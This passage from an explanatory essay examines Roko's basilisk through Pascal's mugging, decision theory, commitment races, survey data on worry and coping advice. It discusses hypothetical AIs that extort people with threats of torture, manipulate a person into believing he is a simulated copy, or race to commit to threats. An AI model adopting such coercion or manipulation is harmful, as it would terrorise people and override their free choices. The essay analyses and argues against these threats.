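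Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that this penalty could override very strong evidence. If a theory in physics implied that our choices affect 10^100 people, a penalty of one in 10^100 would make us reject it even if every experiment supported it.

The penalty also offers little protection against the basilisk, because the threat can involve just one victim, and making her punishment longer doesn't increase the number of people she affects. One could apply the penalty to years of experience instead of people, on the grounds that very few moments determine the course of a billion years. But then someone planning a long and happy life would have to doubt that her decisions today could affect much of it.

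If the AI threatens to torture a million copies of her, the penalty may even make things worse. Under the penalty, she is unlikely to be the one person whose choice decides what happens to all the others. If the copies would share her experiences, this also gives her a reason to think she is one of them, which is what the boxed AI wanted Dave to believe.

### Should people just accept the numbers?

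Some philosophers think the alternatives are worse than accepting the original conclusion. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) uses "fanaticism" to mean the view that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough benefit is better than a certain modest one. He admits that this sounds absurd, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000.

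Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a dilemma. They can say that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number can change which option is better. But if it is worth giving up one life for a 1% chance of saving 200, it seems equally worthwhile to give up a million lives for a 1% chance of saving 200 million. Otherwise, they have to accept that an imperceptible change in probability can matter more than any change in value, as it does at Monton's threshold.

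Rejecting fanaticism can also make our choices depend on things we can't affect. If total value has a limit, the good an action does depends on how close the world already is to that limit. We might then need to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt to decide whether to take a gamble today.

These are good arguments, but they support obeying the basilisk less than they may seem to. Wilkinson defends fanaticism about moral value, whereas the AI threatens to hurt one person. He thinks Monton's point that we live only once has force when people choose for themselves. When many people make moral choices, their gains and losses can average out, so a policy of taking long shots may benefit the world as a whole. Zhao similarly argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that most agents should want to maximise expected moral value consistently over a long series of choices. Neither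 argument shows that a person should give up something she values to avoid a tiny chance of being tortured herself.

Another approach keeps most ordinary calculations without requiring people to pay the mugger. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) relies on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if its outcome is at least as likely to meet any given standard, and more likely to meet some standard. In the basilisk example, refusing gives the person a better chance of losing nothing, while complying gives her a better chance of avoiding torture. Neither option dominates when the two are considered on their own, so she may refuse.

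Tarsney shows that this can change when people are already very uncertain about how good the world will be. A gamble with a higher expected value may then dominate a safer option, unless its advantage depends on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme result. This explains why people should usually follow expected value and when they can stop. But the uncertainty he has in mind arises for people who care about the total value in the world. It's less clear how much uncertainty someone faces if she cares only about her own future. The rule also doesn't forbid her to comply with the threat.

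### Is an AI more believable than a mugger?

People who fear the basilisk often reject the comparison with Pascal's mugging because many people expect somebody to build a superintelligence, while hardly anyone expects to meet a wizard from outside the universe.

They are right that this makes the basilisk more believable. One in a million is ten billion times as likely as one in 10 quadrillion, the chance Pascal gave the mugger. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* also warns that people misuse the term by applying it to any case with very high stakes, because a mugging needs a very small probability too. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe isn't being mugged if she tries to prevent it.

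However, the chance that matters is the chance that complying will save this person from punishment, and only the first guess in the table concerns whether an AI will exist. Being certain that it will would only double that guess, from 0.5 to 1. Complying would then be worth 20, enough to change the verdict in this example. But if she also lowered the fourth guess from 0.001 to 0.0004, complying would be worth only 8 and she should refuse again.

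News about progress in AI may give her a good reason to raise the first guess. It gives her very little evidence about whether an AI would punish people for past choices, and even less about whether she could recognise a bluff. It also makes it more likely that an AI will punish people for helping, so it doesn't show which danger is greater.

In one way the mugger's threat is more believable than the AI's, because he is there in person and has said what he wants. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely, since the mugger might just as well kill people for paying. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The mugger's words are therefore evidence, though very weak, that refusing is more likely than paying to lead to the deaths. Nobody has heard a demand from Roko's AI, so the person in the example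 has to base her 1% imbalance on her own guesses about what it would want.

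## Would giving in be rational if the threat were credible?

Suppose all the earlier objections fail. The AI will exist and will punish people who refused to help it. People today can predict this, they know what would count as helping, and the expected harm from refusing is greater than the burden of helping. Should they help?

The condition *p* × *H* > *c* does not account for the possibility that people who are known to refuse threats may receive fewer of them.

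### Threats and offers

Nobody could live by refusing every proposal that comes with a condition, because even a baker keeps his bread unless the customer pays. In "Coercion", Nozick tried to separate threats from offers by comparing each proposal with the normal course of events. A gunman who says "your money or your life" is making a threat because his victim would otherwise have walked home unharmed, while the baker is making an offer because his customer would otherwise have had no bread.

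Nozick saw that what normally happens can differ from what people have a right to expect. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer when compared with an ordinary day, but a threat when compared with how anyone should treat another person. Nozick suggested comparing it with whichever of the two the slave would prefer, which makes it a threat.

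Someone choosing a policy needs a narrower test, which is whether the other party would do the harmful thing even if it couldn't influence her. The slave owner would, so a slave who never bargains still gets beaten. Robbers, however, have little reason to visit a town where nobody ever hands over a wallet, because the gunman presumably threatens people only to influence them. The test shows when refusing can make people safer, but not who is in the wrong.

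On this test, Roko's AI is making a threat, because it would have no reason to torture people who lived before it if it couldn't influence them. An AI that enjoyed torturing idle people would do it anyway, so a policy of refusing would be no protection. Describing the plan differently doesn't change the result. Suppose the AI says it will revive dead donors and leave everybody else dead. That is an offer if it would otherwise have revived nobody, and a threat if it would otherwise have revived everybody.

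### A blackmailer who predicts the answer

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the decision theories on a case they call mechanical blackmail, which resembles the earlier story of the researcher with the virus. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by sending the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts people perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the target to pay. The target receives the blackmail letter.

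As in that story, a causal decision theorist pays to avoid the larger loss. An evidential decision theorist also pays, because learning that she had paid would be better news than learning that she hadn't. Their willingness to pay makes both of them good targets for threats.

A functional decision theorist refuses to give in, even after receiving the letter. She reasons that if her way of deciding led her to refuse, the blackmailer would have predicted this and never run the program. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly therefore never sends her a letter.

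The blackmailer may make mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that she runs the program on somebody who would refuse. A policy of refusing then loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, while a policy of paying loses $1,000, so refusing is better if *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% chance, which makes the average loss from refusing $900. At 0.11% it would be $1,100, and a functional decision theorist would pay. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.011%, which must be a slip, because refusing would then lose only $110.)

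So under functional decision theory, giving in is sometimes rational. People should refuse only if *e* is smaller than the loss from complying divided by the harm. With the figures used earlier for the basilisk, a loss of 10 and a harm of 1,000,000,000, *e* has to be below one in a hundred million. If the AI were certain to exist and wrongly punished one committed refuser in a million, refusing would lose 1,000 on average and helping would lose 10, so a functional decision theorist would help. The worse the punishment, the more reliably the AI has to leave refusers alone for refusing to be worthwhile.

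Two other cases show how the theories differ. In the first, a driver finds a woman dying of thirst in the desert. He is an excellent judge of people and will take her to town only if he predicts she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so a causal or evidential decision theorist would keep the money. The driver predicts this and leaves her behind. A functional decision theorist would pay, so the driver rescues her. He would have driven past if he had nothing to gain from her, so on the narrower test he is making an offer.

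In the second case, a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to her that he has sent the letter because either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. An evidential decision theorist pays because paying would prove that the house is sound, even though it has no effect on whether there are termites.

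| Theory | Mechanical blackmail | Driver in the desert | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pays | Would not pay, so he leaves her | Refuses |
| Evidential | Pays | Would not pay, so he leaves her | Pays |
| Functional | Refuses | Pays, so he rescues her | Refuses |

Yudkowsky recommended a similar combination in his 2010 reply to Roko. He described an equilibrium in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He thought this was obviously right, although a formal proof would require a better version of his decision theory.

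He has also described a milder way of refusing. Two people can share $10 if they agree on how to split it, and otherwise they get nothing. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6. He would agree slightly less than five times in six, so that the other person averages slightly less than $5 and would do better by asking for a fair share. Against someone who keeps demanding $6, Yudkowsky averages about $3.33, which is less than the $4 he would get by always agreeing.

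### Is it rational to refuse once the letter has arrived?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls its advice about blackmail "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines a blackmailer who demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. You are certain that nothing like this will happen again, so refusing can't protect you later. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may get blackmailed less often, but you already have been, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

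The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes a similar objection with a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

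Functional decision theory recommends the left box. If your way of deciding led you to take it, the predictor would almost certainly have left it empty, and you would have saved $100. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb in it. He thinks any plausible decision theory should accept a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the best option when you know exactly what each one will bring.

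Defenders reply that MacAskill should start his analysis before the prediction is made. At that point, planning to take the right box means losing $100 almost every time, while planning to take the left box means a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning. Even if burning is as bad as losing $10 billion, that chance amounts to an expected loss of a hundred-trillionth of a dollar. One commenter on MacAskill's post argued that a decision problem should include how people come to face it, and that we should judge a theory by how well its followers do over all the possible outcomes.

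Following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave you worse off. Imagine that a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, in which you win $2 or lose $1. He pays winners only if he predicts that they would have paid him had they lost. Once you have lost, paying the dollar gains you nothing, so under the principle you should keep it. People who follow the principle therefore never collect a win, while people who would pay gain 50 cents per toss on average.

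These replies show that refusing was a good plan to have. MacAskill can accept that, because he thinks we should assess people's characters separately from their acts. In his view, the best sort of person to be may be one who refuses blackmail, even though refusing is irrational once the blackmail happens. Schwarz suggests instead that someone designing a successful agent could give it a sense of pride, so that it would rather suffer than submit. Evolution may have given people a similar trait. In the mechanical blackmail case, a causal decision theorist who valued defying the blackmailer at more than $999,000 would refuse to pay.

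The LessWrong user dxu argued that refusing is rational even after the letter arrives. The blackmailer has to imagine how you would react, and you might be the person she is imagining. If you refuse, you are probably that imagined person, and your refusal stops her from writing to the real you. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself. He seems right about an ordinary blackmailer, whose guesses about people aren't conscious. dxu's argument is stronger if the prediction is a detailed simulation, as in the story of Dave and the boxed AI.

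### What would have happened otherwise?

Functional decision theory also has a technical problem, because applying it requires working out what would happen if a decision procedure gave a different answer. A mathematical function gives only one answer to a given input, so this is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption. It would then follow both that refusing prevents the blackmail and that refusing causes it.

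Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general account of how to reason from such assumptions, but they reply that other theories face a similar difficulty. In a world where physical laws fix everything in advance, a causal decision theorist also compares several acts although only one can happen. This is a fair point about the word "could", but it doesn't provide the missing account.

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. Whether it does the same sums as ours depends on how people there use the minus sign, not on anything inside the machine. If they use it to mean "positive", the two calculators do the same sums, but if they use it as we do, the foreign one gives the opposite answers.

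His objection matters in practice. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might not model your reasoning, and might know only whether you are Scottish or English and that Scots usually take one box. Similarly, a blackmailer might write to every Scot because Scots usually pay. Functional decision theory treats this pattern as a mere statistic, so a Scot who follows the theory would pay. Refusing protects her only from threateners whose predictions depend on how she decides.

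*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026) sketches a version of functional decision theory meant to avoid the problems that Schwarz and MacAskill identify. It argues that when a predictor acts on what people would do in situations that may never arise, the question becomes the old game theory problem of whether to pay a blackmailer.

People who worry about Roko's AI are not yet in the position that Schwarz and MacAskill describe, because they have received no letter and the AI has not yet decided whom to punish. They are more like the target on the day before the blackmailer chooses whether to run the program, when all sides agree that it is better to be someone who would refuse. Even causal decision theory can recommend becoming such a person at that stage. The AI will look at people's records after they have acted, so a firm refusal now could cause it to leave someone alone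 later.

### Is it too late to start refusing?

People can't rewrite their own code, but they do bind themselves to some extent. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) compares this to deciding in the evening to get up early, which makes some people get up even when they no longer feel like it. The post recommends committing, as soon as possible, to always do what it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who keeps this commitment refuses blackmail and pays the driver in the desert, without having to believe that she can influence the past.

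The causal AI in the earlier retro-blackmail problem saw no point in becoming a refuser once the researcher had stolen its code. The post argues that humans rarely face this difficulty, since nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail. A future AI hasn't predicted anyone yet, so a person who was frightened last year can decide to refuse today and still be a refuser when the AI makes its prediction.

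She might worry that the AI would see through her resolution. But if an AI knew exactly how each person would have responded to every policy it could adopt, it would gain nothing by threatening people who would refuse anyway. It could threaten only those who would help just to avoid punishment, and since they would help, it would never have to punish anyone. A refuser is in danger only if the AI is mistaken about her or has a rule of punishing every refusal.

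An AI could have a reason for such a rule. If it spared stubborn people, everyone would have a reason to become stubborn, and the AI would gain nothing from the threat. In the earlier examples, punishing every refusal was worthwhile if the policy won over just 1% of people, and one person's refusal wouldn't change that. If she knew that the AI had adopted this rule and would stick to it, then under functional decision theory she should help. She might then wish she had committed to refusing before the AI committed to its rule.

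### Racing to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when both sides think this way. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window first wins, as long as the other driver sees him do it and can still steer. Kokotajlo thinks this race to commit first arises for any agents that care only about the consequences of their actions and not about how they got into the situation. Such agents are bullies and cowards, in that they make threats whenever they gain by it and give in whenever they have nothing to gain by resisting.

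An agent moves first if the other agent learns of its commitment before making one of its own, regardless of which acts earlier in time. An AI that doesn't exist yet could therefore move before a person who works out what it will commit to and then adapts. One person who feared the basilisk worried that it had already moved first in this way.

The person being threatened has heard only other people's guesses about what the AI would commit to. If she can respond to the AI's choice by imagining it, the AI can also respond to hers by reading about her. Being more intelligent or coming later doesn't settle which of them has to adapt to the other.

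Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only among agents who behave foolishly when someone else appears to have made a commitment. If everyone answered unfair demands as he would answer the demand for $6, nobody would gain by making them early. Kokotajlo agrees that properly rational agents would probably cope, but he isn't confident that the AIs people build will be that rational. Wei Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and says he has made little progress. He suspects the best anyone can do may be to race as cleverly as possible.

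An agent that never gives in can still get hurt, even though it can't be exploited. A threatener may commit to punishing refusal before it knows how many agents will refuse, and then carry out the punishments at a loss. In Kokotajlo's example, two well-meaning AIs each decide early on to punish bullies, but they have slightly different ideas about what counts as a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war.

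*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that agents avoid modelling each other until they have committed themselves. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw in this argument and now claims only that, if both sides race, the proposal could stop a slight overlap in their demands from leading to disaster. For example, without some such arrangement, two agents who committed to taking $5.50 and $5 of the same $10 would both get nothing because their demands exceed the total by 50 cents.

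Other researchers try to make failed threats less harmful. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off however the bargaining turns out. One idea in this field is to give an AI a substitute goal, such as preventing the creation of a particular worthless object. If the AI cares about this goal as much as it cares about preventing real harm, a threatener can threaten to make the object instead, and nobody suffers if the threat fails.

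### Does giving in invite more threats?

If the AIs most inclined to extortion find that it works, other AIs have a reason to threaten people too, including some that would punish people for having obeyed the first ones. When someone on LessWrong asked for a reason not to fear the basilisk, one reply compared giving in with the Anglo-Saxon kings' payments to Viking raiders, who took the money to leave and then came back for larger sums.

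This argument is weaker for an AI that only wants people to build it, since it needs that help only once, and stronger for the many other AIs that might want something else. A person who gives in to a threat that no one has sent, because of an argument, has no obvious reason to reject the next one. If she hears 20 such arguments and sacrifices 10 units for each, she gives up 200 units, provided the demands don't conflict.

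Someone who gives in to such a threat also makes herself vulnerable to manipulation by living people. Anyone who can describe a future AI convincingly can add a demand that suits him. Unlike the AI, he can see whether the threat works and try again.

### The people threatened as a group

If too few people help to build the AI, it never exists and punishes nobody. Suppose that 1,000 people know about the threat, that the AI can't be built without help from at least 100 of them, and that, if built, it will certainly punish everyone who refused. If helping would make a person worse off by 10 units and punishment by 1,000, whether she should help depends on how many others do.

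| What she does | Too few others help | The others are one helper short | Enough others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Helps | −10 | −10 | −10 |

There are two stable results. If nobody helps, everyone gets 0 and no single person can do better by helping. If everybody helps, everyone gets −10 and no single person can do better by refusing, because the AI would still exist and would punish her. Everyone prefers the first result. A person who cares only about herself should refuse unless she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that enough others will help.

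Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar problem with ten voters. Voting costs each of them $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Ten causal decision theorists stay home unless they already expect the others to turn up. Ten functional decision theorists vote, because each knows the others are reasoning the same way. People threatened by an AI could all refuse for the same reason.

Real people are less alike than those ten voters, so one person's refusal may be weak evidence of what the others will do. But unlike the AI, people can talk to each other, make promises and pass laws. Refusing is also easier to coordinate than voting, because it takes no effort and, in the example, up to 99 people can give in without bringing the AI into existence.

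The weak point is that people may build powerful AI for other reasons, such as making money or curing diseases, even if everybody ignores the basilisk. If the AI will exist whatever the frightened people do, refusing to help can't save them. But their help would also make no difference to the AI, so it would have no reason to threaten them. Their refusal does more to prevent the AI when their help matters more to it.

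### Helping to create a torturer

Someone who gives in also makes it more likely that the AI will exist and torture other people. In the table column where the others are one helper short, her help brings the AI into existence, and up to 900 people lose 1,000 each.

Usually one person's help makes much less difference. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of existing and a million refusers, including her, each face an expected harm of 1,000. If she helps, she avoids her own 1,000 but raises the AI's chance of existing by 5 in a billion, which is one hundred-millionth of the original chance. This raises the expected harm to each of the others by 0.00001, or about 10 in total, which is far less than the 1,000 she avoids.

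The balance could be very different for a leading AI researcher. If her help raises the AI's chance by 1 in 100,000, the expected harm to the others rises by about 20,000, while she still avoids only 1,000. Helping would seem worth it to her only if she cared about herself more than 20 times as much as about each of them. So the people who could help the AI most also have the strongest moral reason to refuse, even before they consider what else it might do.

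Roko's AI complicates the question because it is supposed to save lives. If a donor thinks those lives outweigh the suffering of the people it would punish, she has a reason to donate even if the AI never threatens her. The threat adds only a selfish reason, which is to avoid being punished herself.

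## Do such threats move people in fact?

Roko knew of one person the idea had badly frightened, an anonymous member of the Singularity Institute who had nightmares. This is a second-hand report, and he didn't say whether the person gave more money or did anything else the AI would have wanted.

In 2010 Yudkowsky gave preventing more nightmares as one of his reasons for banning the topic. In 2014 he wrote that, so far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten by it". The two statements are consistent, because the second was about whether anyone had given a future AI a motive to hurt them, not whether anyone had lost sleep.

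Journalists later suggested that belief in the basilisk was common. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* claimed that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the assumptions behind the argument. According to LessWrong's wiki, none of the outlets making such claims had cited any evidence except the ban. Gwern, a LessWrong user, thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that people who had never met anyone affected by it were so sure who was affected and how. The Wikipedia article *Roko's basilisk* also mentions later doubts about reports that users had panicked.

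### Figures from LessWrong's readers

The best figures come from a 2016 survey of people who read LessWrong and related blogs. Of the 1,469 who gave an opinion on Roko's argument, 75 (5.1%) said it was correct. Another 23.1% said it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 71.8% said it was wrong. The 5.1% may be too high, since eight of the 75 also said they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was.

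The survey also included a question about the longest time people had spent worrying about it.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A minute or less | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 0.9% |

More than half of these people reported some worry, but only about a fifth of those who answered a separate question said they had ever felt anxiety about the basilisk. Many who reported worry were probably counting a few seconds of uneasy thought. That explanation fits less well for the 13 people at the bottom of the table, five of whom said they had worried for more than a year.

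The believers were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), as Roko's AI would have wanted. But they gave only about 5% of the money that respondents reported donating, roughly their share of the respondents. People who had worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to donate, but their most common donation was $10, whereas Roko's AI demanded all of a donor's disposable income. The person who analysed the results suspected that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to find the basilisk frightening. That seems the simplest explanation, though the survey can't confirm it. The figures are also self-reported and the groups small, so one person lying about a large donation could change the results considerably.

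The survey is ten years old, and its respondents chose to take part. Someone terrified of the basilisk might well have avoided the questions about it. Only eight people skipped the question of whether they had heard of it but answered the first question after the basilisk section, so at least this kind of avoidance was rare.

More recently, LessWrong moderator Raemon said in 2023 that the site got about one worried new user a month. This can't be turned into a percentage, because nobody knows how many people come across the idea, or how many are frightened but never post. One reader who replied to *Worrying less about acausal extortion* had been thinking about such threats for around ten months and still felt stuck.

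In April 2026 another LessWrong user went further and argued that a rational person who had already thought deeply about the basilisk would try to speed up AI progress. The user publicly argued for complying but doesn't report having complied.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied reactions to the basilisk in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). She argues that expecting a superintelligence with plans of its own can be a form of implicit religion, in which people who consider themselves secular return to religious ideas and stories. Her sources include two Reddit threads from 2015 whose posters promised in the titles to slay the basilisk or reveal its flaw. People may write such refutations out of fear or just because they enjoy the puzzle. Her work helps explain why the idea affects some people so strongly, but she doesn't measure how many people react this way.

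### Being polite in case of an uprising

Far more people say they are polite to chatbots because they fear what AI may do later. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* describes a December 2024 survey by its publisher, Future, of 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK. About half of them used AI. Of the American users, 67% said they were polite to it, and 18% of those polite users gave a possible AI uprising as their reason. The British figures were 71% and 17%.

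The survey figures imply that 12% of the respondents who use AI are polite to it out of fear. That is about 6% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 60 people, some of whom may have been joking. TechRadar mistakenly applies the 12% to all respondents.

A larger share of people expect our past behaviour towards AI to be taken into account somehow one day. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* found this view among 39% of 2,000 respondents.

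This resembles the basilisk, since people are changing what they do now because of how a later AI might judge them. But saying "please" takes almost no effort. The user is also talking to an AI that already exists, and perhaps hopes that its successors will be grateful. Roko's threat is meant to make people give up something valuable to help build the AI. To test for that, a pollster would have to ask people whether fear of a future AI had led them to give up a month's salary, and I expect almost nobody would say yes.

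### The Zizians and other alleged cases

In the 2016 survey, about a fifth of those who answered thought ideas like the basilisk were dangerous for social reasons, for example because a cult might use them. Since 2025, journalists have linked the basilisk to a group that outsiders call the Zizians.

The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports that in February 2026 seven members of the group were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial. Members had links to six violent deaths since 2022: those of a landlord in California, a member's parents in Pennsylvania, a border agent in Vermont and two Zizians. US authorities regard Jack "Ziz" LaSota as the group's leader. Moise's *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (2026) reports that LaSota denied a federal weapons charge and had not been charged with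 any of the killings by that November.

There is good evidence that the group cared about AI. The Independent lists it among their shared interests, along with veganism, animal rights and gender identity. Byron (2025), in *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us*, writes that they expect AI to rule humanity and see ensuring its benevolence as their job.

The evidence about the basilisk itself is thinner. Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), which introduces an article by the journalist Evan Ratliff, mentions the basilisk as one of several difficult ideas in the group's story. *The Zizians* lists it as one of four parts of the group's philosophy, but its author, Mojave, is a pseudonymous critic of the group. A headline that the website Futurism files under *Roko's basilisk* goes much further, calling the group a "Roko's Basilisk Murder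 Cult".

That label suggests that people killed because of the basilisk, but nothing in these accounts supports this. It's hard to see how shooting a border agent would help anyone build an AI. Mojave also lists functional decision theory as part of the group's philosophy, and under that theory, people should usually refuse blackmail. So the basilisk may have influenced how members thought without frightening any of them into obeying it.

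Writers have also used the idea to explain the behavior of AI companies. In September 2026, Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* compared the basilisk argument to the attitude of AI developers who warn that AI could kill everyone but keep building it. In both cases, it argued, people treat the AI as inevitable and forget that they could decide not to build it. This is a fair criticism of the basilisk argument, but not evidence that any developer fears punishment. Developers who want money, or who expect a competitor to build the AI if they don't, would behave the same way.

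### Do frightened people make the threat worthwhile?

Some people who fear the basilisk treat that fear as a reason to expect punishment. They argue that the idea deeply disturbs many people, that some of them will probably act on it, and that an AI would therefore benefit from a policy of punishing those who don't.

Suppose that 1,000 people comply and each of them raises the AI's chance of existing by one in a billion. Together they raise it by one in a million. Another million people knew about the threat and refused, and the AI punishes all of them. The policy is worthwhile only if a million punishments cost the AI less than a millionth of what existing is worth to it, so each one must cost less than a trillionth. (This assumes that the AI was almost certain to exist anyway. If it had only one chance in ten of existing, it would rarely be there to punish anyone, so each punishment could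 cost it about ten times as much.)

If the AI will run for a billion years, a trillionth of that time is still almost nine hours. A computer that could simulate human minds at great speed might inflict a terrible punishment in far less time. So the computing power required may not by itself deter an AI that is indifferent to its victims.

The gain is more doubtful, because it still depends on a link between the AI's choice and the helpers' choices, and people who would also have helped a bluffing AI don't count towards it. If 990 of the 1,000 helpers would have done so, the real policy adds only ten, and the limit falls from nine hours to about five minutes. People who get their fear from a forum post would probably help a bluffing AI too, and if that is true of all 1,000, the policy gains nothing.

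Frightened people who oppose the AI, as Roko did, would reduce the gain further.

### Why fear isn't evidence

People who fear the basilisk also point out that many of them are still afraid after reading the objections, even though they would much rather not believe in it. They conclude that something must be wrong with the objections.

But a fear is evidence of a danger only if people would be less likely to feel it without the danger. A child can be just as afraid of a monster under the bed when there isn't one. Nobody has observed the AI, so people's fear can't be a response to anything it has done.

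The fear also seems to depend on who hears the argument. In the 2016 survey, people with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, were much more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk. This gives another explanation of why some people remain afraid when others don't, though it doesn't prove that they were wrong.

Forum discussions can also make the objections look less convincing than they are. If 1,000 people hear the argument and 990 find an objection convincing, most of those 990 will stop talking about it. The other ten may keep posting for months, so a visitor to the forum will mainly meet people whom no objection has satisfied.

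### Advice for people who can't stop worrying

Raemon noticed that explanations rarely helped. A worried user would read an explanation of why acausal threats don't work on humans, then ask about a special case it hadn't covered. He came to think that many of these users were in a loop where worrying about the basilisk and looking for reassurance kept them anxious. He thought they might get out of it by finding something else interesting to think about, but not by understanding the subject perfectly.

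He suggests that anyone who has been distressed for more than a week should consider why they are still thinking about it. They may be responding sensibly to an important question, or be curious about the philosophy. They may also be in an anxiety spiral, or have already been anxious for another reason and attached the feeling to the basilisk. He thinks the last two are more likely for people in distress, although it is hard for them to tell.

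He also argues that it's better to stop thinking about acausal threats either way, because thinking about them makes things worse if they're dangerous and worrying wastes time if they aren't. This leaves out the possibility that the threat is real and more thought would reveal a way to avoid it, so the argument works only for someone who already has good reason to think that very unlikely. One commenter expected worried readers to be indignant at being told to move on without an argument about the threat itself. Raemon admitted that he had no good general test for when someone has thought enough about a frightening idea. He thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and he doesn't want people to dismiss that just because it's frightening.

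His practical advice is mostly ordinary:

- Get enough sleep, food and exercise, and spend time with friends. Someone who finds exercise difficult could start with a ten-minute walk.
- See a psychiatrist if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive. Raemon guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical treatment is involved in more than 30% of cases that last over a month.
- Talk to a therapist, or try a self-help book on cognitive behavioural therapy. Another commenter added that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help with anxiety about it.
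- Ask a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations of a couple of hours, preferably in person. The limit reassures the friend that this won't go on forever, and the aim is to understand enough to move on.

He also suggests reading about acausal normalcy, Critch's idea that advanced civilisations would share norms, as a less frightening way to think about the subject. But the reader who had been thinking about such threats for ten months found that the idea made them a bit scarier.

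Raemon calls all of this his first guesses, and says he has never seen anyone who was really worried stop worrying. But he knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and live ordinary lives without fear of extortion. The 2016 survey also gives some reason for hope. In total, 331 people said they had felt anxious about the basilisk at some point, but only 89 said they were worrying about it when surveyed, and 60 of those said it was only because they worry about everything.
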